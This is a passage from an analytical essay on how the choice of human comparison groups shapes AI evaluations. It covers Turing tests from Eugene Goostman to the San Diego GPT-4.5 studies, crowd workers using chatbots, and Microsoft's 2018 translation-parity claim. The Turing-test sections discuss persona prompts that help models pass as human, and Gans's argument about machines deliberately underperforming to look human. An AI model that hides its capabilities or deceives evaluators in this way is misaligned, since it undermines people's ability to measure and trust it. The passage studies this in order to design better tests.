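Shieber, unimpressed, wrote in his American Scientist review of Christian's book about the contest (2011) that the winner is only the person easiest to distinguish from the particular tricks of the chatbots entered that year. He is right, and any human baseline in an indistinguishability test likewise measures how easily judges can tell the people from the particular programs entered. Preparation like Christian's makes the same program do worse, but how much worse is unknown, because he was one person facing a few judges and his success doesn't show that the preparation caused it. Still, an organiser who coached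 all the hidden people this way would be running a harder test than one who told them to be themselves, and the programs' scores from the two tests could not be compared.

### Eugene Goostman

The program Eugene Goostman claimed to be a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine. At the Royal Society in 2014, it took part in 30 five-minute tests, each with a different judge and against a hidden person. It convinced 10 judges that it was human, according to Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*. The University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) announced this as the first time a program had passed the Turing test. The pass mark was disputed, the sample was small, and the persona was also a problem.

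The program's creator, Vladimir Veselov, said openly that Eugene could claim to know anything, but "his age also makes it perfectly reasonable that he doesn't know everything". Critics quoted in Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014) said that the persona masked odd responses. For example, when a judge in the 2012 tests asked Eugene whether he came from Russia or Ukraine, he answered "Agree" and remarked on what a fruitful conversation they were having. He later complained that the judge was asking a poor little boy tricky questions, and the judge marked him as definitely human.

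The organisers had made such a boy more believable. Warwick and Shah (2016), in *The Importance of a Human Viewpoint on Computer Natural Language Capabilities*, report that the 2014 judges knew in advance that the hidden people might include children and non-native speakers of English. On the score sheet, judges who decided that a witness was human also had to say, if they could, whether the witness was a child, a teenager or an adult, and whether they were a native speaker.

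Suppose native-speaking adults average 100 on a scale of sensible conversation, with a standard deviation of 10, and teenagers writing in a foreign language average 80, with a standard deviation of 15. A witness who scores 70 is three standard deviations below the average adult, and a judge would rarely meet an adult who scores that low. The same score is only two-thirds of a standard deviation below the average teenager, which is not unusual.

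PARRY and Goostman exploited this in different ways. PARRY was compared with real paranoid patients, so judges compared like with like, though the patients were few. Goostman wasn't compared with 13-year-old Ukrainian boys. Each hidden person was compared with all five programs in turn, so the organisers can't have matched them to any one persona. The persona changed only the kind of person judges had in mind. A fairer test would have compared Goostman with real Ukrainian teenagers writing in English, and judges might then have noticed that the teenagers answered questions that Goostman dodged.

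Tests of newer chatbots still use this device. Temtsin and colleagues see a strong resemblance between Goostman and the prompt in a 2024 test of GPT-4, which asked for a terse young person who used slang, made spelling errors and didn't take the game very seriously. GPT-4 converses far better than Goostman and needs fewer excuses, but the persona still affects what judges forgive. A researcher could measure this effect by running one model under two personas, assigned at random.

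### Collins and Frischmann

The sociologist of science Harry Collins has a general account of when a machine can stand in for a person. In *The Shape of Actions* (1998), he and the philosopher Martin Kusch distinguish two kinds of action. People carry out a *mimeomorphic* action by repeating the same behaviour each time, as a golfer tries to do with a swing. In a *polimorphic* action, such as greeting someone, the right behaviour depends on the social setting. A colleague who greeted you in exactly the same words and tone every time you passed would soon seem to be mocking you.

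Collins argues that machines can replace people in mimeomorphic action because people have already stripped it of everything that depends on context. If a call centre requires its staff to read from a script, a machine that reads the script reproduces everything a caller could check. It doesn't have to understand the call, since the staff weren't allowed to use their understanding either. When a machine matches people at such work, the result is therefore largely due to the script. On this account, tightening the script will improve the machine's result relative to the staff's even if the machine stays the same.

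Language models challenge the idea that a machine can replace people only where their behaviour is routine. Open conversation is clearly polimorphic, and models now handle a great deal of it without its first being reduced to a routine. Collins can reply that the models learned from text written by people who did understand the setting, and that short tests are too easy. In *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018), he called for much more demanding Turing tests. The reply has some force, but accepting it still means giving up the idea that routine behaviour is necessary for replacement. Routine behaviour is still sufficient, and the call centre example depends only on that.

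Collins's account also fits the historical cases imperfectly. The paranoid patients didn't behave in a fixed, repeatable way. One of them told his interviewers a running story about Hell's Angels, drug dealers and his time in the service. PARRY benefited because irrelevant replies were common enough among such patients for a psychiatrist to excuse them. In terms of the simplified test, the patients' average was close to the program's for irrelevant replies, which would otherwise have exposed it, and the patients also varied a good deal. Both make the judge's task harder.

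Conformity among the patients could have had the opposite effect. If they had all told long, connected stories of persecution, a program that forgot its last answer would have stood out. Judges took Clay for a machine because they assumed that people vary little in what they know about Shakespeare, and she knew far more than they expected. If every hidden person had been a Shakespeare scholar, and the judges had known it, her knowledge would have marked her as human, and a program that muddled the plots would have had no chance of passing. Similarity among the people compared makes the test harder for a machine when they share a trait it can't copy, and easier when they share its failings.

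*Reverse Turing Tests* (Danaher, 2016) describes the legal scholar Brett Frischmann's proposal to turn the test around and ask when people become hard to distinguish from machines. Frischmann is interested in how people come to be that way, and he starts from the "rules and rooms" that Turing built. Typed messages from a hidden room conceal whatever would immediately give a machine away, but also most of what makes a person recognisable. An afternoon in such a room can make Kevin Warwick look like a machine, so it is reasonable to ask how years of working through forms, scripts and prompts might affect people.

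Frischmann suggests testing four abilities. Two, arithmetic and producing random numbers, mainly illustrate the method, and Danaher doubts that a machine-like result on either would mean much, since some people are just good at sums. The third is common sense, which people may lose by relying on technology, as when a driver trusts a map app over what they can plainly see through the windscreen. The fourth is rationality in the economist's sense of having consistent preferences and acting to maximise them. Frischmann worries that policies meant to steer people towards rational choices will make them look more like machines.

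Danaher's example of such a policy points to a weakness in the fourth test. Many American employers automatically enrol staff in a pension plan with contributions that rise over time, and staff can opt out. Most stay enrolled through inertia, and so end up with the choice that a rational planner would have made. A test that looked only at the choice would class these savers as machine-like, although they did nothing. Behaviour can therefore become more uniform without any change in how people think. To show that an environment has changed the people themselves, a researcher would have to test them outside it, ideally after randomly assigning some of them to it.

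The distinction hardly matters for a human baseline, though, because the baseline consists of what people produced in the test. If the environment made their answers alike, the baseline will show little variation.

### Do people now write and talk like AI models?

Frischmann's machines were logical and good at arithmetic. Language models have other habits, including favourite words such as "delve" and "meticulous", which researchers can count. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak et al., 2025) counted words in more than 15 million abstracts from 2010 to 2024. It projected each word's 2024 frequency from its earlier use and looked for words that far exceeded the projection. It concluded that language models had been used on at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts, and on as many as 40% in some groups of papers.

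This is strong evidence that scientists use language models to write. But we can learn little from it about how they would write unaided, which is what matters if a test's organisers can prevent participants from using AI.

Speech is better evidence on that point, since people usually talk without a model's help. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, Yakura and colleagues (2024) analysed about 740,000 hours of academic talks on YouTube and podcast conversations, and found that words typical of ChatGPT became abruptly more common after its release. However, speakers often prepare academic talks in writing, and some will have had a model draft the script. In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson and colleagues (2025) studied only unscripted speech, using 22 million words from science and technology podcasts. They found a moderate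 increase in words associated with language models and no consistent change in a set of synonyms, which makes a change of topic a less likely explanation. But words also come into fashion without AI, and people on technology podcasts aren't typical speakers.

An experiment in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to showing cause. In it, 118 people in India and the United States wrote short texts on cultural topics, with or without suggestions from an AI model. The suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing towards American styles. This shows that writing with a model makes people's texts more alike, but not whether the effect lasts once the suggestions stop.

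There is some evidence that people's own language has changed, but not much, and most of it concerns single words. The effect on a Turing test today is probably small. In the simplified test, the judge's accuracy would fall from 76% to 74% if people moved a tenth of the way towards the machine. It would stay at 76% if people and the machine also became a tenth less varied.

### Study participants who answer with AI

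A more immediate problem is that some people in a comparison group may hand the task to a model. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky et al., 2023) studied 44 online workers paid to summarise medical abstracts. It used keystroke records and a classifier for AI-written text to estimate that 33% to 46% of them had used a language model. The sample was small, and the task was easy to paste into a chatbot. A later paper by the same group, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, put the figure at around 30% for a similar task. Asking workers not to use a model and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut that by about half. The AI-assisted summaries were good but resembled one another.

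In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked participants from a popular recruitment platform whether they had used a language model to help answer open-ended survey questions, and 34% said they had. This is a share of people rather than of answers, so the share of AI-written answers in a typical study could be much lower, but some people will not have admitted to using a model. They also compared answers that people had written before ChatGPT existed with answers from language models, and found that the models' answers were more uniform and more positive.

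Researchers have long screened out careless participants with attention checks, such as an instruction buried in a question to tick a particular box. These checks no longer help much against AI. Westwood (2025), in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, built an automated respondent that passed 99.8% of them. This shows that such respondents are possible but doesn't measure how common they are. Estimates of prevalence are also uncertain, and the earliest come from 2023, when far fewer people used these models, so it would be rash to assume that the share has fallen.

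Suppose judges in an indistinguishability test can pick the person 90% of the time when a person really wrote the "human" answer, but a third of the "human" answers come from the same model as the machine's. The judges can only guess on those pairs, so their overall accuracy falls to ⅔ × 90% + ⅓ × 50% = 77%, and the machine's win rate rises from 10% to 23%.

When a model supplies some of the answers in the human comparison group, people and the model look more alike than they are, which weakens a claim of parity. If people working alone score 70% and the model scores 85%, a group in which the model supplied a third of the answers will average 75%, and the model's lead shrinks from 15 points to 10. If the model scores only 55%, the group will average 65%, and the model's deficit shrinks by the same amount. Researchers would then need about twice as many answers to detect the difference, so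 a study of fixed size is more likely to find "no significant difference", whichever side is better.

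## The San Diego Turing test: one system, two groups of people

Few Turing tests show how much the choice of people matters, because most organisers recruit only one group. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the same test with students at the University of California San Diego and then with workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Two of the AI systems passed with the Prolific workers but failed with the students.

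### How the games worked

The 126 students had an average age of 21 and received course credit, while the 158 Prolific workers had an average age of 39 and received money. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as witness. The interrogator chatted with a person and a machine side by side on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which was the person. Players sent one message at a time, each with at most 300 characters. The median game lasted 4.2 minutes, with eight messages in each conversation, so interrogators usually saw only about four replies from the hidden person before choosing.

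In an earlier San Diego test, each interrogator talked to a single witness, and OpenAI's GPT-4o passed for human 77% of the time. An interrogator with only one witness has to compare it with a general idea of how people chat, and can wrongly call nearly everybody human. The split screen prevents this, because exactly one of the two witnesses is a person. It also makes the result depend more on the hidden people, since the machine competes directly with one of them.

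The main systems were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, which newer models have since overtaken. Jones and Bergen gave each of them two prompts. In the minimal prompt, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. They also gave it recent news and facts that people in the group would know, such as the pay on Prolific or the psychology courses running at San Diego. The persona prompt added instructions to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen also tested two weaker systems for comparison, GPT-4o with the minimal prompt and ELIZA, the 1960s therapist program.

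Jones and Bergen chose the persona and the two main models after trying five prompts and seven language models in an exploratory round, but they accepted whoever signed up as human witnesses. GPT-4.5 with a persona had therefore gone through a selection process that the people it competed against had not.

### The same systems in two groups

The win rates below cover 1,023 games.

| AI witness | Students | Prolific workers | Difference (points) |
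|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69.2% | 75.5% | 6 |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona | 45.4% | 64.7% | 19 |
| LLaMa-3.1, minimal prompt | 26.4% | 47.1% | 21 |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 27.7% | 42.1% | 14 |
| ELIZA | 18.3% | 27.4% | 9 |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 16.7% | 25.4% | 9 |

Jones and Bergen counted a system as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50% and interrogators could still pick out ELIZA. When prompted to adopt a persona, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa passed in both groups. With the minimal prompt, they passed on Prolific but clearly failed among the students. Someone who had seen only the Prolific results would have concluded that both systems could pass without a persona.

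Those two passes are weak because the samples were small. GPT-4.5 with the minimal prompt passed with a win rate of 42% over 76 games, but would have failed with the same rate over about 110. But the difference between the groups does not depend on the pass mark. All six systems did better on Prolific. Across all games, student interrogators correctly picked the person 61% of the time, compared with 47% for those on Prolific. The 95% confidence interval for that 14-point difference runs from about 8 to 20 points, and is somewhat too narrow because each person played several games. UC San Diego's announcement, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, describes the students as "slightly better", which understates a difference large enough to reverse two of the results.

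For LLaMa, changing the people moved the win rate about as much as changing the prompt. The persona raised it by 19 points among students and 18 among Prolific workers. Switching from students to Prolific workers raised it by 19 points with the persona and 21 without it. The persona had a larger effect on GPT-4.5, adding 33 to 42 points, and with it GPT-4.5 won most of its games in both groups. The 6-point difference between the groups in that condition is small enough to be chance.

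### Common ground

Jones and Bergen suggest that the students did better because they had more common ground with the hidden person, meaning shared culture, language and experience. A student can ask another student about the latest slang or where to get lunch on campus. A Prolific worker may have nothing in common with the hidden person except that both work on Prolific. The minimal prompt gave the models a little of this shared knowledge, including a list of psychology courses, but it didn't describe what everyday life on campus is like.

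This is plausible, but the transcripts support it only partly. If local knowledge explained the students' whole advantage, they should have done better mainly in games where they asked about campus life or similar things. Jones and Bergen sorted the interrogators' questions into types and found that the students were more accurate with all but one of them. The difference was largest in games with questions about logic and mathematics or about current events. Such questions don't obviously draw on campus life, although a student may have a good idea of what other students can work out in their heads.

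The students also asked these harder questions more often, while Prolific workers more often asked about emotions or tried to get the witness to say something taboo. Across both groups combined, interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, while 61% included small talk, which suits a chatty persona.

The persona's age may have helped the machine on Prolific, but it cannot be the main reason for the better results there, since the systems without a persona also did much better on Prolific. The persona was close in age to the students, who knew well how a 19-year-old types, and about twenty years younger than the average Prolific worker. Eugene Goostman's supposed age caused a similar problem in 2014.

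People who share a culture may still mistake the machine for a person. The students picked GPT-4.5's persona over their fellow students as the human in 69% of games. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a Turing test that a language model passed in Finnish, with participants from Tampere University's recruitment database. Finnish speakers presumably share more references with one another than a random pair of English-speaking internet users does. However, the test was small, and the 36 people who finished, out of 66 who registered, may have been the keener ones.

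### Interrogators or witnesses?

In each San Diego study, the same people took turns as interrogators and human witnesses. The design therefore can't show whether the students were better at questioning or better at seeming human. It is also possible that the groups didn't differ in either skill and that students were easier for other students to recognise, as the common ground account implies.

Researchers could tell these explanations apart by mixing the pools. The table shows how often interrogators would pick the person if each explanation alone were true. Jones and Bergen observed only the results in the first and last rows.

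| Interrogators | Human witnesses | Better questioning | Better witnesses | Common ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Students | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Students | Prolific workers | 61% | 47% | 47% |
| Prolific workers | Students | 47% | 61% | 47% |
| Prolific workers | Prolific workers | 47% | 47% | 47% |

The exit surveys do little to explain why the students did better. None of the factors of age, knowledge of language models or frequency of chatbot use predicted an interrogator's accuracy in both groups, so the students probably didn't do better because they were young or used chatbots more. Students who thought they had done well tended to be more accurate, but there was no such link among the Prolific participants. This suggests the students were noticing something real, though it might have been a quality of the people they were talking to.

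In another San Diego experiment, reported in *Judging the Judges*, Rathi, Bergen and Jones (2025) had students read transcripts of single-witness tests that other students had just conducted. The readers were right 60% of the time and the original interrogators 64%, not a significant difference. In the 2024 transcript study, student readers had done no better than chance, but they were reading conversations among people recruited through social media. Readers agreed with the original interrogator's verdict 68% of the time when both came from the same pool and 55% when they did not.

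Students did better with conversations among people like themselves than with other conversations. This fits the common ground account better than the idea that students are simply sharper interrogators. The evidence is only suggestive, because the comparison is between two experiments with different models and a different mix of witnesses. It also doesn't show how much of the San Diego difference came from witnesses who tried harder.

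### How hard the witnesses tried

The human witnesses had an objective. On the public version of the game, UC San Diego instructs them to convince the interrogator that they are human, which partly answers Hill's question about what the hidden person is supposed to do. But witnesses and interrogators got the same credit or payment whether or not they succeeded, so a witness could finish the job by typing "idk" four times. Nobody had to pass a quiz on the rules.

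Someone re-analysed the public transcripts and reported on an internet forum that many of GPT-4.5's wins came against people who gave minimal answers or none. According to the post, GPT-4.5 replied about three times as fast as the people, who began to win once they had sent seven or eight replies. If that is right, the 73% win rate of GPT-4.5's persona across both groups partly reflects how little some people typed in five minutes.

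The analysis was informal, and the published results support it only weakly. Jones and Bergen found no significant relationship between the number of messages in a game and the interrogator's accuracy. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) reused the transcripts to test AI systems as judges, and kept only the longer conversations, 557 pairs in all. The original interrogators had been right in 55% of these games, compared with 53% in the full set, and the two personas' win rate was 60% rather than 65%. This gives the forum post some support, but most of the result remains. A length filter would also miss any witness who wrote a fair amount without saying much.

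ELIZA's win rate puts a rough limit on how many Prolific witnesses could have been useless. Some may have been so unresponsive that interrogators always picked the machine as the human, even when it was ELIZA. Since ELIZA won 27% of its games on Prolific, at most 27% of the witnesses there can have been like this. If that 27% were removed, GPT-4.5's persona would still have won 66% of the remaining games.

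The limit is looser if interrogators found an unresponsive person about as convincing as ELIZA but always less convincing than GPT-4.5. Then up to 55% of witnesses could have been unresponsive, and GPT-4.5 might have won only 46% of its games against the rest. That extreme is unlikely, because it requires unresponsive witnesses to account for all of ELIZA's wins. Some interrogators wrote that they chose ELIZA because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect from an AI. Still, the ELIZA check can't rule out that unresponsive witnesses contributed a good part of GPT-4.5's lead.

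Careless interrogators who guess pull every win rate towards 50%. Their guessing could have helped the systems with the minimal prompt to pass on Prolific. But it could not have raised LLaMa's win rate with the persona prompt from 45% among the students to 65% on Prolific, because guessing alone cannot push a win rate past 50%. Prolific interrogators must have been actively choosing LLaMa over the person, either because they misread the clues or because the person gave them poor ones.

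The transcripts contained clues to which witness was human. Hager and colleagues report that GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, picked the human conversation in 89% of their pairs when it analysed only what the witnesses had written. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 78% of pairs overall and in 59% against the personas. Jones and Bergen call a machine with a 50% win rate in a three-party test indistinguishable from a person, but the transcripts support the narrower claim that these interrogators could not distinguish it.

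Jones and Bergen explain that a machine can seem more human than real people because interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of a person, and a model can fit that idea better than an actual person does. They add that the people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. This would be easy to test, and the result would show how much of the machine's advantage came from having better instructions than the people had.

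### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Jones and Bergen later repeated the test with 205 Prolific workers and a fixed length of 15 minutes, so that nobody could finish early. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. The median conversation grew from 8 messages to 22.

| AI witness, Prolific workers | Five minutes | Fifteen minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (five) or GPT-5 (fifteen), persona | 75.5% | 59.3% |
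| LLaMa-3.1, persona | 64.7% | 55.6% |
| ELIZA | 27.4% | 16.8% |

Both personas passed again, and the number of messages again made no detectable difference to accuracy. This is the best evidence against the view that the machines passed only because people had too little time to type. The forum post suggested that people reliably began to win against GPT-4.5 after seven or eight replies. If that were so, they should have won most of these games, since the typical witness sent about eleven replies.

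The machines' lead was smaller in the longer games. GPT-5's advantage over the people was only just significant, and LLaMa's was not. The fall from 75.5% to 59.3% can't be attributed to the extra time alone, because the model changed too. LLaMa and ELIZA appeared in both versions, and each lost about ten points, though either fall could be chance. We would also expect such falls if ten more minutes helped interrogators a little, or if a fixed length forced idle witnesses to say something.

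Only Prolific workers, the group with whom the machines had done best, took the longer test. They still could not pick out LLaMa's persona after fifteen minutes. Students had judged it to be human only 45% of the time in five-minute tests, and it would have failed if they had done modestly better. The replication therefore doesn't show whether the result would hold for students given more time.

### Paying people to catch the machine

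Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, criticise the San Diego test for having no quiz or bonus. They also object that each person plays both roles over eight rounds, which may confuse people and lead an interrogator who has just caught one machine to expect the next to behave the same way. They note that interrogators got worse at detecting the AI as the rounds went on, although practice should have made them better. Jones and Bergen found that the number of games played had a significant effect among Prolific workers but not among the students. The Prolific workers may have grown bored, or they may have grown more confident in a bad rule for spotting the AI because nobody learned after a round whether they had been right.

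Rahimov and colleagues designed an "enhanced" test to fix these problems and compared it with a simple one. They recruited both groups through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and accepted only workers with a long record of approved work.

| | Simple test | Enhanced test |
|---|---|---|
| Chat partners | One, always an AI | A person and an AI |
| Length | 2 minutes | 5 minutes |
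| Pay | $0.50 | $0.50, plus $0.50 each for interrogator and witness if the interrogator is right |
| Quiz on the instructions | No | Yes |
| Correct, model without persona | 28 of 41 (68%) | 27 of 29 (93%) |
| Correct, model with persona | 18 of 41 (44%) | 22 of 31 (71%) |

The shared bonus puts the two people on the same side, as in Turing's original game, and gives the witness a reason to think about what the machine would fail to say instead of just answering questions. People in the enhanced test exchanged about 14 messages per five-minute conversation, compared with eight at San Diego under the same limit. That looks like greater effort, though the websites and recruitment also differed.

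The improvement of about 25 points in each comparison is probably real, but the estimates are very imprecise. With samples this small, the true effect for the model with a persona could be anywhere from 5 to 49 points. It is also impossible to tell what caused the improvement, because the length, number of chat partners, pay and quiz all changed together. Part of the improvement would have happened with no extra effort. In the simplified test described earlier, a judge who leans towards neither verdict and is right 68% of the time with one witness would be right about 75% of the time when comparing two.

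The enhanced test also doesn't show that the San Diego machines would have failed under better conditions, because Rahimov and colleagues used Llama 3.2 1B, a model about four hundred times smaller than the LLaMa that Jones and Bergen tested. Measuring the effect of effort would require running the San Diego games with a strong model, assigning half the pairs at random to receive the shared bonus, and keeping everything else the same. Offering a bonus to only the witness in some games and only the interrogator in others would then show whose effort matters. The cost would be modest, at fifty cents a bonus.

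### Machines that expect too much of people

Trying harder helps people only if they know what to look for. In the San Diego test, some of the most accurate verdicts came from interrogators who noticed gaps in a witness's knowledge. One wrote that the witness "didn't know something that any AI should know". A machine can pretend not to know things to avoid detection, but it then has to judge correctly what a person would not know.

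The economist Joshua Gans (2025) builds a theoretical argument on this in *Capability Inversion*. A machine can deliberately underperform to look human, but it cannot exceed its own ability. Tasks that people can do and machines cannot would therefore expose it, but these become scarcer as machines improve. Gans proposes instead looking for tasks where the machine's estimate of human ability is too high, because there it will hold back too little and perform suspiciously well. He argues that one such task is enough to prevent the machine from reliably passing a test designed to exploit that error.

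Suppose that people can solve a type of puzzle in their heads 30% of the time. The machine could solve every one, but it overestimates the human rate as 60%, so it deliberately gets 40% wrong. An interrogator who gives both witnesses one such puzzle, picks whoever fails, and guesses if they tie will identify the person 65% of the time. After ten puzzles, an interrogator who picks the witness with fewer right answers will be correct about 91% of the time, even though each of the machine's answers, taken alone, could have come from a person.

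A machine could learn the true figure, but Gans expects some errors to persist, because a machine that learns mainly from successes has few examples of how people fail, and because it lacks the bodily experience that would explain some of those failures. Researchers could test whether this holds for current models by asking a model to predict how often people will get various tasks wrong, and then giving the tasks to people.

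The argument also requires the interrogator to know the human success rate better than the machine does, but that rate depends on who the hidden people are. If the hidden people in the example were mathematics students who solve 60% of the puzzles, the machine's estimate would be right and the ten puzzles would not help tell them apart. If they were bored and answered at random, or looked up the answers on another screen, an interrogator relying on the 30% figure would be misled. Students questioning other students can make a fair guess at what the hidden person finds hard. That may be one reason their advantage at San Diego was so large in games with logic and mathematics questions, although Jones and Bergen did not test this explanation.

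## The 2018 claim that machine translation matched professional translators

In March 2018, Microsoft (2018) announced that its researchers believed they had built the first system to translate sentences from Chinese news articles into English "with the same quality and accuracy as a person". The researchers published their translations and ratings. Over the next two and a half years, three other groups repeated the comparison using this material, and each found the human translations better. The groups nearly always reused the original translations, so the result changed because of who judged them, what the judges saw and which texts they judged.

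### Microsoft's test

Hassan and colleagues' definition of parity requires only that scores for the human and machine translations show no statistically significant difference. They used 2,001 news sentences from the 2017 contest of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), an annual event at which developers compare their systems. A translation company supplied the human version, and its translators were told to work from scratch, without online translation engines. The machine version came from Combo-6, a system that chose among candidate translations from nine neural networks and handled each sentence separately.

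In each round of rating, fifteen bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence with one English translation at a time and moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show how accurately the English conveyed the meaning. Hassan and colleagues mixed in deliberately damaged translations and excluded workers who failed to mark them down. The workers also rated two other human translations and the output of several other machine translation systems.

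| Translation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Combo-6 | 69.0 |
| Human, from scratch | 68.5 |
| Human, correcting the output of Google Translate | 67.3 |
| Human, supplied with the WMT test | 62.1 |
| Google Translate | 54.1 |

Combo-6 tied with the translators who worked from scratch and significantly outscored the other two human versions. Hassan and colleagues deserve credit for basing their claim of parity with professionals on the strongest of the three human baselines.

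These scores pool three rounds in which almost the same workers rated the same sentences. Hassan and colleagues also ran one round on each of three new samples. The from-scratch human version scored higher than Combo-6 in all three, by 0.7, 2.1 and 1.4 points. None of these leads was significant, so each round counted as parity under the definition. Hassan and colleagues did not pool the samples because they adjusted each worker's scores to that worker's average, and workers in different rounds had seen different sentences. Still, three leads in the same direction suggest a small human advantage that no single round could confirm.

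Hassan and colleagues made a narrower claim than the headlines suggested and did not extend it to other languages or subjects. Arul Menezes, who helped lead the project, told Microsoft's AI blog that the team had tested a "best-case situation" for data. Chinese and English have plenty of translated text to train on, and general news uses fairly common vocabulary.

### Chinese text that began as English

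Of the 2,001 Chinese sentences, 1,001 came from Chinese news and 1,000 were translated from English news. The WMT organisers needed test material for both directions of translation, so they had each set translated into the other language. For the second set, Microsoft's system and the human translators were translating English news back into English from somebody else's Chinese.

Translated text tends to be simpler, more explicit and more conventional than text originally written in the same language. Linguists call these features *translationese*. In *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), Toral, Castilho and colleagues checked the WMT sentences for them by dividing the number of different words by the total number of words in samples of equal length. The ratio was 13% higher for the original Chinese than for the translated Chinese, so the original Chinese had a more varied vocabulary.

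They then reanalyzed Microsoft's ratings, separating the two kinds of text. Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2020), in *Statistical Power and Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, did the same for the sentences behind the headline result.

| Source text | Distinct sentences | Human, from scratch | Combo-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originally Chinese | 92 | 67.1 | 64.3 |
| Translated from English | 89 | 70.0 | 73.8 |
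| Both | 181 | 68.5 | 69.0 |

The tie came from averaging two opposite results that nearly cancelled out. Human translators led by 2.8 points on text originally written in Chinese, while the machine led by 3.8 points on Chinese text that had been translated from English. Both scored higher on the translated text, the machine by 9.5 points and the human translators by only 2.9.

The two analyses differ on how strong the evidence is for a human lead. In Graham and colleagues' table, that lead is not statistically significant, but the machine's lead on translated text is. Toral and colleagues used all of Microsoft's ratings, including those of the fresh samples, and allowed for differences between raters, between sentences and in sentence length. They estimated a human lead of about 5 points on text originally written in Chinese, which became significant when they fitted their model to those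 sentences alone. Their estimate is better because it draws on more sentences.

Two likely reasons for the machine's gain are that the Chinese was simpler and that some of it was poor. One English headline in the set was about an industrial loft in downtown Los Angeles (DTLA) getting a cozy makeover. The Chinese version wrongly implied that the loft was carrying out the makeover. Microsoft's human translator translated this as "A comfortable makeover was provided to the open factory building design of DTLA", and the machine translated it as "DTLA's open-plan factory loft has undergone a comfortable makeover". Both professional translators who later rated the pair preferred the machine's version. Toral and colleagues suspected that the human translators were inexperienced or had lightly corrected a machine's output, but they had no direct evidence. Their examples also all came from the half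 of the test that was originally in English.

Text of this kind raises scores in other languages too. Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2019), in *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, split the ratings of systems in the 2017 and 2018 WMT contests by the original language of each sentence. Nearly every system scored higher on sentences first written in the target language. The average gain ranged from under 2 points for Russian-to-English to 18 for English-to-Latvian. The systems' order usually changed little, because nearly all of them gained. A ranking of systems can therefore still be valid, but a comparison with people is biased if human translations gain less. Such text also doesn't represent what users need, since few people want Chinese that was translated from English to be translated back into English.

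### Professional and non-professional raters

Toral and colleagues also collected new ratings from two professional translators and three language technology researchers who had no translation qualifications. The raters saw a Chinese sentence, along with the sentences before and after it, and ranked three English versions: Microsoft's human translation, Combo-6 and Google Translate. Toral and colleagues then used the rankings to calculate a score for each version with TrueSkill, which works somewhat like a chess rating. A version gains points when raters rank it above another, and only the differences between scores are meaningful.

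| | Human | Combo-6 | Google Translate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two professionals, originally Chinese text | 2.25 | 1.20 | −3.46 |
| Three non-professionals, originally Chinese text | 1.32 | 0.94 | −2.27 |
| All five, originally Chinese text | 1.94 | 1.20 | −3.14 |
| All five, text translated from English | 0.77 | 1.06 | −1.83 |

The last two rows repeat the pattern in Microsoft's ratings. The human version was significantly ahead on text originally written in Chinese, and the machine version was slightly but not significantly ahead on text that had been translated into Chinese.

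In the first two rows, the professionals put the human version 1.05 points ahead of Combo-6, a significant difference, while the non-professionals put it 0.38 points ahead, which was not significant. Toral and colleagues conclude that non-professionals miss subtle faults and are too lenient towards machine translations.

The professionals also agreed with each other more, though they still often disagreed about which translation was better. Toral and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if raters agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. On the 18 articles that all five people rated, kappa was 0.254 for the professionals and 0.130 for the non-professionals. If raters would agree a third of the time by chance, the professionals agreed about 50% of the time and the non-professionals about 42%. One non-professional stopped after those 18 articles. Among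 the four people who rated all 49, the values were closer, at 0.265 for the professionals and 0.196 for the non-professionals.

Disagreement among raters is enough to narrow the gaps between scores, just as random clicking pulls a win rate towards 50%. The non-professionals scored Google Translate 3.6 points below the human version, while the professionals scored it 5.7 points below. Google's output was clearly the worst of the three, so part of the narrower gap for Combo-6 is probably due to noisier ratings in general, not to a particular difficulty in spotting the faults of a good machine translation.

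The small number of raters also makes it hard to attribute the difference to professional training. All three non-professionals were native Chinese speakers, while one of the two professionals was a native English speaker and may have noticed clumsy English more readily. The TrueSkill scores had 95% confidence intervals about one point wide on average, so a gap of 1.05 in one group and 0.38 in the other could easily come from chance.

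### Single sentences and whole articles

Professional raters in another study found a significant difference in accuracy only when they saw whole articles. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, recruited professional translators with an average of 13.7 years' experience and paid them about $189 each, far more than crowd workers usually get. The translators compared Microsoft's human version with Combo-6, using only articles from Chinese newspapers. They picked the better version or declared a tie, both for isolated sentences in random order and for complete articles.

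Four translators judged *adequacy*, meaning which version better expressed the Chinese original. Another four, who did not see the Chinese, judged *fluency*, meaning which version was better English. Läubli and colleagues later replaced one fluency judge for the articles because that person had failed to reject several scrambled texts planted as a check.

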